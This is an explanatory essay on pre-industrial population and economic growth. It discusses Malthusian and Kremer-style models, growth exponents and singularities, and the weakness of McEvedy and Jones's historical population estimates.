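# Radiocarbon Population Estimates and the History of Growth Before the Industrial Era

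## Population as a measure of economic growth before industry

A radiocarbon population estimate reconstructs how a region's population rose and fell over thousands of years. Archaeologists build one by dating charcoal, seeds and bones from many sites and counting how many fall in each period, on the assumption that more people leave more remains. They have used this method since the 1980s, mostly to study prehistory. The estimates are also useful for economic history, because population size is the main evidence for how fast economies grew before about 1800, and most published population figures for that period are educated guesses.

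Economic growth is faster now than it was in antiquity. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), while the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. Economists disagree about whether growth has accelerated more or less continuously since the first farmers, or jumped a few times and changed very little in between. The answer also matters to forecasters, some of whom extend the long-run trend into this century.

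### Why economists count people

Nobody kept national accounts in the Bronze Age, so economists use population to measure growth. They base this on an argument Thomas Malthus made in 1798. In a Malthusian economy, extra output ends up supporting more people, so income per person stays near subsistence. This happens if better-off parents raise more surviving children and if the supply of land is fixed, so that each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before.

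Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, set out a simple version. Let L be the number of workers, X the amount of land, A the level of technology, and α a number between 0 and 1 that captures how much land matters in production. Output per worker is then

y = (AX / L)^α

Adults spend a fixed share γ of their income y on children, and a child costs ρ to raise, so each adult has γy/ρ surviving children. The model gives every child a single parent for simplicity, so population holds steady when that number is one, or y = ρ/γ. Technology therefore doesn't affect income at the steady state, but it does affect the steady population, which is proportional to A times X.

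Suppose α is one half and technology doubles overnight. Income per person rises by 41%, and so does the number of children. Because the next generation is larger, its income per person is only 19% above the original level. One generation later, the population is 68% larger than at the start and income per person is 9% higher. Eventually the population doubles and income per person returns to its original level, so total output also doubles.

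Before industry, output grew at the same rate as population over long periods. Roodman relies on this when he estimates world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices by multiplying 4 million people by $400 per person a year, a standard figure for subsistence. For most of its length, a chart of world output since the ice age is a population chart in different units, so it can't independently confirm the population figures.

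The Malthusian prediction can be tested, at least roughly. Ashraf and Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500, using the time since each country took up farming as a proxy for its technology. Across 147 countries in 1500, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with a population density about 1.1% higher, after allowing for soil, latitude, continent and access to water. The effect on income per person was not distinguishable from zero, and the estimates for income were about a tenth the size of those for density. The density result is more convincing than the income result, because historical incomes exist for far fewer countries, too few for the check on causation that Ashraf and Galor ran on density. Another concern is that Angus Maddison, who compiled the incomes, had filled gaps by assuming a Malthusian world. Maddison denied this, and the result held up in the tests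 that Ashraf and Galor designed to address the problem.

In the worked example, population closes half the gap with technology every generation, but in England it caught up much more slowly. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) used wages and population from 1250 onwards to estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population needed more than a century to recover half its losses. Earlier estimates of this recovery time for England range from 107 to 431 years. Wages could therefore stay well above their usual level for centuries, which is hard to reconcile with the strict version of Malthus's theory.

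The same English data show that population can be a good or a misleading measure of growth, depending on the years compared. Between 1300 and 1450 repeated plagues halved the population, and real wages rose substantially. By 1630 both were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300, and Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow at all before 1600. Comparing the populations of 1300 and 1630 would correctly suggest no growth, but the fall in population by 1450 might have been mistaken for a loss of farming knowledge.

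Population is a decent proxy for output over millennia, but it can be badly wrong over a century or two. If income per person doubles over ten thousand years, it adds 0.007 percentage points a year to the growth of output, which is small even by ancient standards. If the same doubling takes three centuries, it adds 0.23 points a year, more than twice the roughly 0.1% a year at which farming populations typically grew.

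The subsistence level is also not quite constant. The skeletons of early farmers are shorter than those of the foragers before them and have more diseased joints. In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, Andrea Matranga (2024) explains this pattern as a trade in which people who settled and stored food ate less on average but no longer starved in the lean season. If that is right, population growth somewhat overstates output growth across the shift to farming.

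### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the proportion by which something increases in a year, and a doubling time is how long it takes to double at that rate. Dividing 70 by the rate in percent gives the approximate doubling time in years (the more exact number is 69.3, a hundred times the natural logarithm of 2). A population growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, at 0.1% in about 700, and at 0.04% in about 1,700. Conversely, a population that doubled in a thousand years grew at an average of 0.07% a year.

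Even these low rates produce large increases over ten thousand years. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Toby Newberry surveys published tables of past population estimates. He gives typical annual growth of about zero for foragers, 0.1% for the farming era and 1% since the industrial revolution, but warns that the underlying numbers are guesswork. If the 4 million people Roodman gives for 10,000 BC had multiplied at 0.1% a year until 1750, there would have been about 500 billion people, some sixty times the number alive today. Starting with a tenth as many people would still give 50 billion.

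So population growth cannot have averaged 0.1% a year over the whole farming era, even if that rate was typical of the centuries with better records. Either growth was much slower for most of the era, or populations often grew at that rate and then lost what they had gained. Neither the arithmetic nor a table with one population figure every thousand years can show which happened.

### Three shapes of growth

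Most of the argument about long-run growth is about one small equation:

growth rate = a × P^b

Here P is the population, a is a constant that sets the overall pace of growth, and b is the growth exponent, which determines how the growth rate changes with population size. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues proposed the equation in 1960.

When b = 0, the growth rate is a regardless of population size, so growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. When b is above 0, a larger population grows at a faster rate, and growth is hyperbolic. In the strict version of hyperbolic growth, b equals 1 and the growth rate is proportional to the population, so doubling the population doubles the growth rate.

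The exponent also fixes how the doubling times shrink. Each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the rest follow:

| Growth exponent | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Infinity arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | never |
| b = 0.55 | 1,000 years | 683 | 466 | 319 | about 3,150 years |
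| b = 1 | 1,000 years | 500 | 250 | 125 | 2,000 years |

The last column is correct because infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time. With b = 1, the doublings take 1,000 years, then 500, then 250, and so on, and their total never exceeds 2,000 years. In general, the time to reach infinity is the first doubling time divided by 1 − 2^(−b), which is finite for any b above zero. With b = 0.1 and a first doubling of 1,000 years, it is about 15,000 years. The date at which the curve goes to infinity is called the singularity. No real population can follow the curve that far, so the equation must fail before then, but it does not show when.

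The 0.55 in the table is an estimate from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay. Roodman added random shocks to the equation and fitted it to world output since 10,000 BC. The estimate has a standard error of 0.05. It is not directly comparable with an exponent for population, because output since 1800 has grown through rising incomes as well as rising population. The economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 theory holds that more people produce more ideas, found an exponent close to 1 for population.

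The difference between those two numbers has caused some confusion. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little support for the claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy. Roodman objected, in a comment on the essay, that this mostly tests whether b equals 1, while the interesting question is whether b is above 0. He has a point, because growth can accelerate without being strictly proportional to the size of the economy, and an exponent of 0.55 still leads to a singularity, though a later one.

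Garfinkel mostly compares hyperbolic growth with the third shape, the step change, in which the growth rate rises within a limited period and stays higher, with no rising trend beforehand. In the equation, b stays at 0 and a jumps. For example, a population might double every 1,700 years for ten millennia and then, within a few generations, start doubling every 70 years. The growth rate ends higher than it began, as it does under hyperbolic growth, so someone with only two or three data points could not tell the two apart.

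In the same exchange, Garfinkel mentions two less tidy possibilities. In one, growth slows within each era until a breakthrough lets it surge again. In the other, which he thinks is more likely, growth before each transition was "a hard-to-characterize mess" under a rough ceiling.

The Malthusian model explains why population follows technology but not how technology changed over time, so it is compatible with several patterns of population growth. A single improvement in farming produces a burst of growth and then a plateau, as numbers approach the region's carrying capacity, the most people it can feed with its current technology and climate. A steady stream of improvements produces exponential growth. Growth accelerates only if improvements come faster as time goes on.

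### When farming began

The obvious candidate for an early step change is the Neolithic transition, the shift from foraging to farming. Matranga counts at least seven populations that invented agriculture independently, in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa, north China, south China, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, count at least 11 centres and date most domestication to two periods, 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and 7,000 to 4,000 years ago.

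The first farmers appeared in the Middle East about 11,500 years ago. In *The Near-Eastern Roots of the Neolithic in South Asia*, Gangal, Sarson and Shukurov (2014) estimate that farming then spread across Europe between 9,000 and 6,000 years ago at roughly a kilometre a year, and towards the Indus at about two thirds of that speed. In *Unravelling domestication*, Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) report that two kinds of millet were being domesticated in northern China by 6,500 years ago and rice in central China around 6,000 years ago. They date the denser villages of East Asia to about 5,000 years ago. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* puts the first domesticated maize in Mexico about 9,000 years ago and its arrival in South America about 6,500 years ago. Eastern North America followed some 4,500 years ago. Matranga's average starting date for farming,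 across all land warm and wet enough for it, is only 4,700 years ago.

All these dates depend on what counts as farming. Some mark the first domesticated plants at a site, while the country-level dates that economists use mark the point at which most people lived mainly from agriculture. The gap between the two can be long. Larson and colleagues report that wheat, barley and rice took 2,000 to 4,000 years of cultivation to lose the wild trait of scattering their own seed. A population boom that comes two thousand years after the first cultivated grain may therefore still be a consequence of farming.

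The spread of dates also makes world totals harder to interpret. Suppose ten regions of equal size each went from no growth to 0.05% a year, one after another over six thousand years. The world's growth rate would rise throughout, because a rising share of people would live in growing regions. A chart of world population would show gradual acceleration, even though each region sped up only once. This pattern would become distinguishable from hyperbolic growth only after the last region had switched, when the world's growth rate would level off at 0.05% instead of continuing to rise.

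Radiocarbon dates can supply population histories for single regions, which can help show whether growth sped up gradually or in a few jumps. If it sped up gradually over ten thousand years, a region that had long been farming should still have grown faster in each millennium than in the one before, apart from setbacks such as plagues and droughts. If growth came in a few jumps, the region's population should have surged at some point after farming arrived and then stayed roughly level, or risen and fallen without a trend, until something else changed.

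## The theory that larger populations grow faster

The best-known reason to expect population growth to accelerate gradually is a feedback loop between people and ideas. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the same land feed more people, and those people have more ideas still. Michael Kremer modeled this loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and compared the model with population estimates going back a million years.

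### How the model works

Output, Y, depends on technology A, population P and land. Everyone works, and the amount of land never changes, so Kremer sets it to one:

Y = A × P^(1−α)

As in the previous section, α measures the importance of land in production, and 1−α measures that of labour. Dividing output by population gives income per person, A / P^α.

The Malthusian assumption comes next. In the simple version population adjusts instantly to any change in income, so income stays at the subsistence level, ȳ, and the population is the number of people that the technology can support at that income:

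P = (A / ȳ)^(1/α)

Kremer suggests a third as a generous figure for land's share. Population (P) then rises with the cube of technology (A), so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The figure is 1% in Ashraf and Galor's version only because they use different units. They measure technology by how much it increases the effective amount of land, while Kremer measures it by how much it adds to total output.

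The last assumption is about where technology comes from. An idea is nonrival, meaning that one farmer's use of a better plough design leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Inventing the plough costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, and that each invention raises technology by a fixed percentage. If g is research productivity per person, then

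growth rate of A = g × P

Population grows 1/α times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of P = (g / α) × P

In the strict version of hyperbolic growth, the growth exponent is 1, so a world of 100 million people grows ten times as fast as a world of 10 million. This is because the larger world has ten times as many potential inventors, and everyone can use what any of them invents.

P in these equations counts everyone who might eventually learn of an invention, so the model doesn't imply that large countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology invented by at least as many people. A small region in contact with a large one should therefore grow faster as the whole connected population grows.

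Population can't keep adjusting instantly to hold income at subsistence, because the population growth this requires rises without limit and families can only have so many children. In the fuller model, population responds to income at a finite speed, so technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, and incomes rise. At high incomes people have fewer children, so population growth peaks and then falls, as it has since the 1960s.

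### Ideas that build on ideas

In the simple version, an invention adds a fixed percentage to technology, so a modern invention adds far more in absolute terms than one made in 5000 BC. The economist Charles Jones (1995) argued that growth models with this kind of scale effect don't fit the record of industrialised economies. Population rose in the decades after the Second World War, but productivity growth held steady or fell. Kremer had seen an earlier draft and adopted its more general equation for research:

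dA/dt = a × P^b × A^c

The left side is the yearly increase in technology. Here b measures how research output responds to the number of people, and it is not the growth exponent. c measures how much existing technology helps people find more. In the simple version, b and c both equal 1.

To get from this to population growth, divide both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of technology as a × P^b × A^(c−1). Then replace A with ȳP^α, the technology needed to keep P people at subsistence. The growth rate turns out to be proportional to P raised to the power

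b − α(1 − c)

and this power is the growth exponent. Suppose existing technology doesn't help at all, so that c is 0, and each person still contributes equally, so that b is 1. If labour's share is two thirds and land's is one third, the growth exponent is 2/3. When the population doubles, people add twice as much to technology each year. But technology is also 26% higher than it was, since supporting twice as many people requires it, so its growth rate rises by a factor of 2/1.26, or about 1.6. Growth still accelerates, only less sharply.

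With land's share at a third, growth accelerates for a fairly wide range of b and c. If b is 1, it accelerates for any c above −2, so it can accelerate even when each discovery makes the next one harder. If b is only a half, growth still accelerates with c at 0, but the growth exponent is then just 1/6, and so weak an effect would be hard to detect in any historical data.

The population curve can't identify b and c separately. If b were 0 and c were 4, technology would speed up its own growth with no help from population, and the growth exponent would still be 1. Kremer rejects this case using modern evidence. If c were 4, the doubling of technology after the war would have raised its growth rate eightfold, which did not happen. He concedes that c might have been about 4 until recently and then dropped, but finds this less plausible. If modern growth has settled into the steady state that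 Jones describes, his figures imply that b is 6/5 and c is 2/5.

### Where the idea came from

In *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size*, Julian Simon (1980) traces the link between population size and invention to William Petty. In 1682, Petty thought an "ingenious curious man" was more likely to be found among 4 million people than among 400.

Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, went further and argued that doubling the number of inventors would more than double the useful knowledge they produced. A larger group covers more related fields, and advances in one field help people in another, as chemistry helps physicists. Creative people also work better around others, which may be why intellectual progress has happened mostly in large cities. In the general equation, this would put b above 1. Kuznets assumed that the extra people would be as well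 educated and equipped as everyone else, and called the argument "clearly venturesome".

Simon modelled the possibility that extra inventors mostly repeat one another's work. He found that duplication becomes less of a problem over time, because each new idea can combine with all the existing ones, so the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of people looking for them. He also printed an objection from the demographer Ansley Coale, who thought history was full of counterexamples, such as classical Athens, with a few thousand educated people, and Renaissance Florence, with about a hundred thousand inhabitants, no more than Trenton, New Jersey.

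Coale's cities show that population is a poor guide to who will be creative in a given century. Kremer can accept that if such differences average out over millennia and don't vary systematically with population, but it is less clear that they do average out. *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a chapter from Simon's popular writing, follows David Hume in attributing China's slower progress to despotism and Europe's faster progress to competition between small states. If institutions can hold back a population as large as China's for centuries, g varies a great deal, and changes in g could matter more than changes in P.

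The equation came from outside economics. In *Doomsday*, the electrical engineers von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) reasoned that people who can communicate form coalitions until they are playing as a single team against nature, and that a larger team plays better. They fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The fitted curve corresponds to a growth exponent of about 1.01 and goes to infinity on 13 November 2026.

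Ester Boserup, a Danish economist, proposed a different way for population to affect technology. *Ester Boserup's Legacy on Sustainability* (Fischer-Kowalski, Reenberg and colleagues, 2014) describes her 1965 thesis as a reversal of Malthus, in which population pressure pushes farmers into more intensive methods they would otherwise avoid. Ronald Lee later combined Boserup's theory with Malthus's and also got accelerating growth. Kremer preferred Kuznets's version because rising incomes should have slowed invention if need drove it, but incomes and technological change rose together over most of history.

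Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1989) put nonrival ideas at the centre of growth theory, which gave Kremer the economic foundation that von Foerster's equation lacked. But Romer concluded that a large population is not enough to produce growth, which depends on the stock of human capital, roughly the skills people have, whereas Kremer's simple model counts everyone equally.

### Growth and population since one million BC

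For his main test, Kremer took estimates of world population at 38 dates from one million BC to 1990. Most of them come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose early figures are educated guesses. He calculated the average growth rate between consecutive dates and regressed these 37 rates on the population at the start of each period. Each extra billion people was associated with a growth rate 0.524 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.026. If technology improved at a pace independent of population, this slope should have been zero. The intercept was close to zero, as the model implies, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

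Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82, the last from only five data points. When Kremer estimated the growth exponent instead of assuming it was 1, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1970.

He also had a good answer to the worry about random errors in the data. If the estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so a low population appears alongside rapid growth. The theory implies the opposite, so random errors should weaken the relationship. But assumptions shared by the people who made the estimates could bias the result either way.

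The fit looks less impressive over the farming era than it does overall. The last column here uses Kremer's slope and leaves out the tiny intercept:

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth per year in Kremer's data | Growth per year implied by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 0.004% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.139% | 0.026% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
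| 1000 | 265 | 0.189% | 0.139% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.249% | 0.223% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.831% | 0.852% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.015% | 1.582% |

In the period beginning in 4000 BC, recorded growth was about 19 times what the slope implies. This barely affects the regression because it minimises absolute errors, and the error here is only 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.4 in the 1960s. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the slope hardly changed, but the share of variation explained fell to 62%. One of his tests suggested that growth before 200 BC was higher than the model predicts, which he attributed to the settlement of new land, biological evolution or chance.

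To test whether his result depended on the industrial era, Kremer reran the regression on samples that started a million years ago and ended at successively later dates. With longer periods weighted more heavily, population was a significant predictor in every sample ending after 4000 BC. However, all of these samples include the change from foraging to farming, and a single jump in the growth rate at that point would produce a positive slope even without later acceleration. His separate regressions for India and China avoid this problem because they begin in 200 BC. Population became a significant predictor by 1600 in India and by 1750 in China.

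The long-run averages he reports are easier to interpret. World population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until AD 1, and by 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. The first increase coincides with the start of farming, so it fits a step change as well as steady acceleration. The second increase is better evidence for Kremer, but it is much too small for the strict version of his theory. If the growth rate had stayed proportional to population, at the ratio needed to go from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, the population would have become infinite around AD 240. A growth exponent well below 1 would fit these figures better.

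If the population figures were sound, the regression would show that growth was faster when there were more people, from early humans to 1990, but not that larger populations caused the faster growth. Kremer points out that few other variables would fit so well, since they would also have to rise at an ever-increasing rate, and the calendar year has almost no explanatory power. He accepts that a series of particular historical events might also fit the data, but sees no reason to prefer that explanation to a simple model with a theory behind it.

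### Landmasses cut off after the ice age

Population, technology and almost everything else have increased together over time, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. Kremer's other test avoids this problem by comparing places at a single date. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and almost entirely isolated several populations from one another. If these populations started with similar technology and density, the larger landmasses had more people, so their technology and population should have grown faster.

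| Landmass | Area (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Model's people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

By 1500 the ranking of the landmasses by technology matched their ranking by size. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four landmasses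 still inhabited would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five, counting Flinders Island, one time in 120.

That is suggestive, but there are only five cases, or four without Flinders Island, where nobody lived in 1500. The odds also depend on the assumption that size affects technology only through the number of people. A larger landmass has more kinds of terrain and climate, and probably more wild species worth domesticating. Ashraf and Galor use the number of such species to explain why some regions took up farming earlier than others. The Old World could have advanced faster for that reason even if extra people contributed nothing, and five cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

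The model predicts the densities less well than the ranking, which is an easier test. Kremer chose the ratio of growth to population that reproduces the Old World's density in 1500, then used it for the other landmasses. The results for Australia and Tasmania are about right, but the predicted density for the Americas is roughly six times too low. The ratio is also about six times the slope he found in the regression. Kremer attributes part of the mismatch to uncertain starting populations, differences in land quality and limited contact across the Sahara. The calculation is so sensitive that raising the ratio by 1% would make the Old World's population infinite before 1500.

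Even with perfect data, comparing landmasses couldn't show whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps. Suppose that each person has a tiny chance of starting a breakthrough such as farming, and that growth is flat between breakthroughs. Large landmasses, with more people, would still have these breakthroughs first. The comparison is evidence that more people produce more technology in the long run, which is half of Kremer's theory. Testing the claim that growth rates rose continuously requires evidence from within each landmass over time.

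### The prediction about growth before 1700

Any serious theory of long-run growth has to allow for the increase around the industrial revolution, so data from after 1700 doesn't help much in choosing between them. Kremer's theory, in which population drives technology, implies that the growth rate had already been rising for thousands of years by then, apart from setbacks. Theories in which growth stayed under a ceiling until some late breakthrough imply no such trend.

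In Kremer's data, world population rose from 5 million in 5000 BC to 425 million in AD 1500. Under the theory, the growth rate should have increased about 85-fold with a growth exponent of 1, or about 19-fold with an exponent of 2/3. The recorded increase is about sevenfold, from 0.034% to 0.249% a year, and it wasn't steady. Growth between 1000 and 200 BC, at about 0.14% a year, was faster than in any period of the following twelve centuries.

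Kremer objected to models with sudden breaks partly because they rarely predict when the break will come, and partly because they treat the periods that produced the wheel, the plough and the compass as stagnant. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, since people could have kept inventing things for millennia without inventing them any faster. McEvedy and Jones, who supplied most of his figures, seem to have held a view closer to the models he criticised. In Kremer's reading of their atlas, population rises after a major advance such as farming and then levels off until the next one.

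## World population estimates built on guesses

Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and did not reach most countries until the nineteenth. For earlier dates, economists rely on estimates compiled from a few surviving counts, comparisons between regions and guesswork. Critics call them guesstimates. Kremer took all his figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from one such compilation, the *Atlas of World Population History* by McEvedy and Jones (1978). The atlas covers every country, and most of its graphs start in 400 BC.

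Colin McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones warned that academics were "certain to find it irritating". In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) went through the atlas to work out where its numbers came from. He concluded that for most countries the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses, and that research that relies on them is unreliable. A revised version of his paper appeared in a journal in 2023.

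### Who copied whom

*Historical Population Estimates* (Caldwell and Schindlmayr, 2002) traces the consensus about world population since 1650 to Walter Willcox, who built on eighteenth- and nineteenth-century work, much of it German. Alexander Carr-Saunders and John Durand modified his figures, and the United Nations endorsed them. Willcox especially wanted to show that population grew in the seventeenth century, because he saw this growth as evidence of the worldwide effect of European expansion.

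Estimates for earlier periods relied on fewer sources and more invention. In 1960, Edward Deevey published figures going back a million years, and Kremer used them for dates before 10,000 BC. Colin Clark covered the period since AD 14 in a book on population and land use. Durand later graded Clark's estimates from A to D. According to Newberry, most got a D, which meant that Clark had assumed a growth rate instead of using data for that time and place. Outside China, none of Clark's estimates for dates before 1750 got better than a C.

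Jean-Noël Biraben acknowledged that he had no time to look for new data for his world population series, so he collected the published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past. In a passage that Guinnane translates, he complained that most authors avoided the uncertainty about ancient times by assuming more or less regular exponential growth. His own series instead reaches 256 million in AD 200, falls to 206 million by 400 and is still only 254 million in 1000.

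McEvedy and Jones drew on Clark, Durand and older work, and many later researchers drew on their atlas. Angus Maddison, whose income figures Ashraf and Galor used, relied on it heavily for the fifteen centuries before 1500 and used it to fill gaps after that. He changed 23% of its figures for 1000 and 40% of those for 1500, sometimes by a lot. For example, he doubled its estimate of Peru's population in 1000. The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE) is a common source for past population and land use. Newberry prefers it to the other long-run series, but describes it as essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones apart from better figures for recent decades and some regional additions. Bradford De Long combined Kremer's population series with modern incomes to estimate world output over a million years, and Robin Hanson then used De Long's estimates to study long-run growth.

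So checking Kremer's figures against HYDE mostly means checking the atlas against itself. The U.S. Census Bureau's table of rival world population estimates has the same problem, because its only source for 4000, 3000, 2000, 1000 and 500 BC is McEvedy and Jones. Several economists have cited the Bureau as support for the atlas because the world totals for later dates are fairly close. Guinnane points out that McEvedy and Jones themselves attributed this agreement largely to their effort to stay consistent with earlier authors.

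The table below takes four series from the Bureau's list. The growth rates are calculated from the figures, using the midpoints of Durand's ranges.

| Series | AD 1 (millions) | 1000 | 1500 | Growth per year, AD 1–1000 | Growth per year, 1000–1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 | 265 | 425 | 0.044% | 0.094% |
| Biraben | 255 | 254 | 460 | 0.000% | 0.119% |
| Durand | 270–330 | 275–345 | 440–540 | 0.003% | 0.092% |
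| United Nations (1999) | 300 | 310 | 500 | 0.003% | 0.096% |

The four estimates agree reasonably well for AD 1000 and 1500, but their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The United Nations figures for AD 1 and 1000 are exactly the midpoints of Durand's ranges, and Newberry could not find out where the United Nations got them. When authors borrow from one another, the spread between their estimates understates the possible error.

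The four series disagree about world population in AD 1, for which McEvedy and Jones give little more than half the United Nations figure. Theirs is also the only series with any real growth over the following thousand years.

Further back, where authors did work separately, their estimates differ enormously. Deevey put the world's population in 4000 BC at 86.5 million, about twelve times the atlas's 7 million. In his series, population grew by 0.07% a year from 8000 to 4000 BC and then by only 0.01% a year until AD 1, which looks like a burst after the start of farming followed by a near-plateau. In the atlas, growth is slow at first and picks up after 5000 BC. Kremer's regression gave almost the same slope for both series, which he took as a sign that measurement error did not matter much. But the rapid growth of recent centuries dominates both regressions, so the similar slopes don't show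 which version of prehistory is right.

### Four million people in 10,000 BC

McEvedy and Jones derived their population figure for the end of the ice age from the density of gorillas, which is about one per square kilometre. Gorillas eat only plants, while early humans were at least half carnivorous, and much less food energy is available to an animal that eats other animals. McEvedy and Jones therefore gave *Homo erectus* a tenth of the gorilla's density, or one person per ten square kilometres of habitable land. Modern foragers, especially Aboriginal Australians, lived at roughly similar densities.

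McEvedy and Jones then estimated that *Homo erectus* ranged over 68 million square kilometres and guessed that a quarter of this was habitable. That gives 1.7 million people. By 10,000 BC humans had also settled the far north, Australia and the Americas, which roughly doubled their territory, and the climate had improved. They concluded that the population had somewhat more than doubled, to nearly 4 million.

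These steps are plausible, and the result is probably good enough to tell whether there were closer to a million people or a hundred million. But if half the range had been habitable instead of a quarter, the same steps would give 8 million. The Census Bureau's table lists 1 to 10 million for this date. Roodman's estimate of world output in 10,000 BC starts from the same 4 million people, so it is at least as uncertain.

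The figures for the next nine thousand years seem to rest on even less evidence. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reports that, as far as he can tell, all of Kremer's estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a decades-old book. That period covers about four fifths of the time between the start of farming and 1800. Kremer had said his figures for dates before 200 BC were based on archaeological and anthropological evidence.

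For example, in the atlas's account of prehistoric Europe, foragers rarely reached a tenth of a person per square kilometre and the first farmers ordinarily lived at one, so the population rose as farming spread. The atlas's estimates double with suspicious neatness, from 5 million in 2000 BC to 10 million in 1000 BC and 20 million in 400 BC.

### How McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps

Guinnane identifies four overlapping ways in which McEvedy and Jones arrived at populations for countries without a census.

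McEvedy and Jones often started from the earliest official count and worked backwards. Historians can do this well when they have records of births, deaths and migration. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield began with the 1841 census of England and Wales and reconstructed annual populations back to 1541. Few places have such records, so McEvedy and Jones appear to have chosen a round growth rate and calculated the population from it. The population change between AD 1 and 1000 is a multiple of 50%, including zero, for 63% of the countries with figures for both dates. In their estimates, Austria gains exactly 250,000 people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800. Their figures for Burma start in 400 BC, but the sources they cite are a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards.

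McEvedy and Jones also gave countries they knew little about the same growth as countries they thought were similar. In 35% of countries, their population estimates exactly double between AD 1 and 1000. Afghanistan has half as many people as Iran in every year before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have equal populations until 1800. McEvedy and Jones defended the general approach by arguing that if population doubled in most European countries between 1000 and 1300, it probably did so in the rest. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in an atlas, but in a statistical analysis, about thirty countries that doubled would count as separate pieces of evidence, even though they may all reflect a single guess.

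McEvedy and Jones often estimated a country's population, especially before 1500, from the number of people its kind of economy could support. They justified their early figures for Poland with likely population densities, and they used farming conditions to argue that Colombia always had two thirds of its region's population until 1500. This is a problem for economists who want to use population as a measure of the economy, because the estimates already depend on McEvedy and Jones's views about the economy. For example, Ashraf and Galor found that places with a longer history of farming had denser populations in 1500. Part of that relationship could come from McEvedy and Jones's belief that such places ought to have been denser.

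Finally, McEvedy and Jones wanted world population to follow a smooth curve. Earlier authors had estimated that the world had roughly as many people in AD 1 as in AD 1000. McEvedy and Jones preferred a figure 100 million lower for AD 1, partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they said everyone agreed on. Guinnane reports that Caldwell and Schindlmayr called this a dangerous circularity. If an economist now fits a curve to the atlas's estimates and finds that a rising curve fits, that result partly reflects what McEvedy and Jones assumed in 1978.

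### The figure for AD 1

Much depends on that choice. The average growth rate between two dates is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the populations, divided by the number of years. The atlas gives populations of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth therefore averaged ln(170/4)/10,000, or 0.037% a year, before AD 1, and ln(425/170)/1,500, or 0.061% a year, after it. The rate rose by almost two thirds, which seems to support gradual acceleration.

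Now replace 170 million with Biraben's 255 million and leave the other two figures alone:

| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC–AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

Growth now slows slightly instead of accelerating. Using Biraben's figure for 1500 as well raises the later rate only to 0.039%, so the result does not come from mixing two series. In the middle row, growth is the same before and after AD 1. The estimates from Biraben, Durand and the United Nations in 1999 are all above this break-even point.

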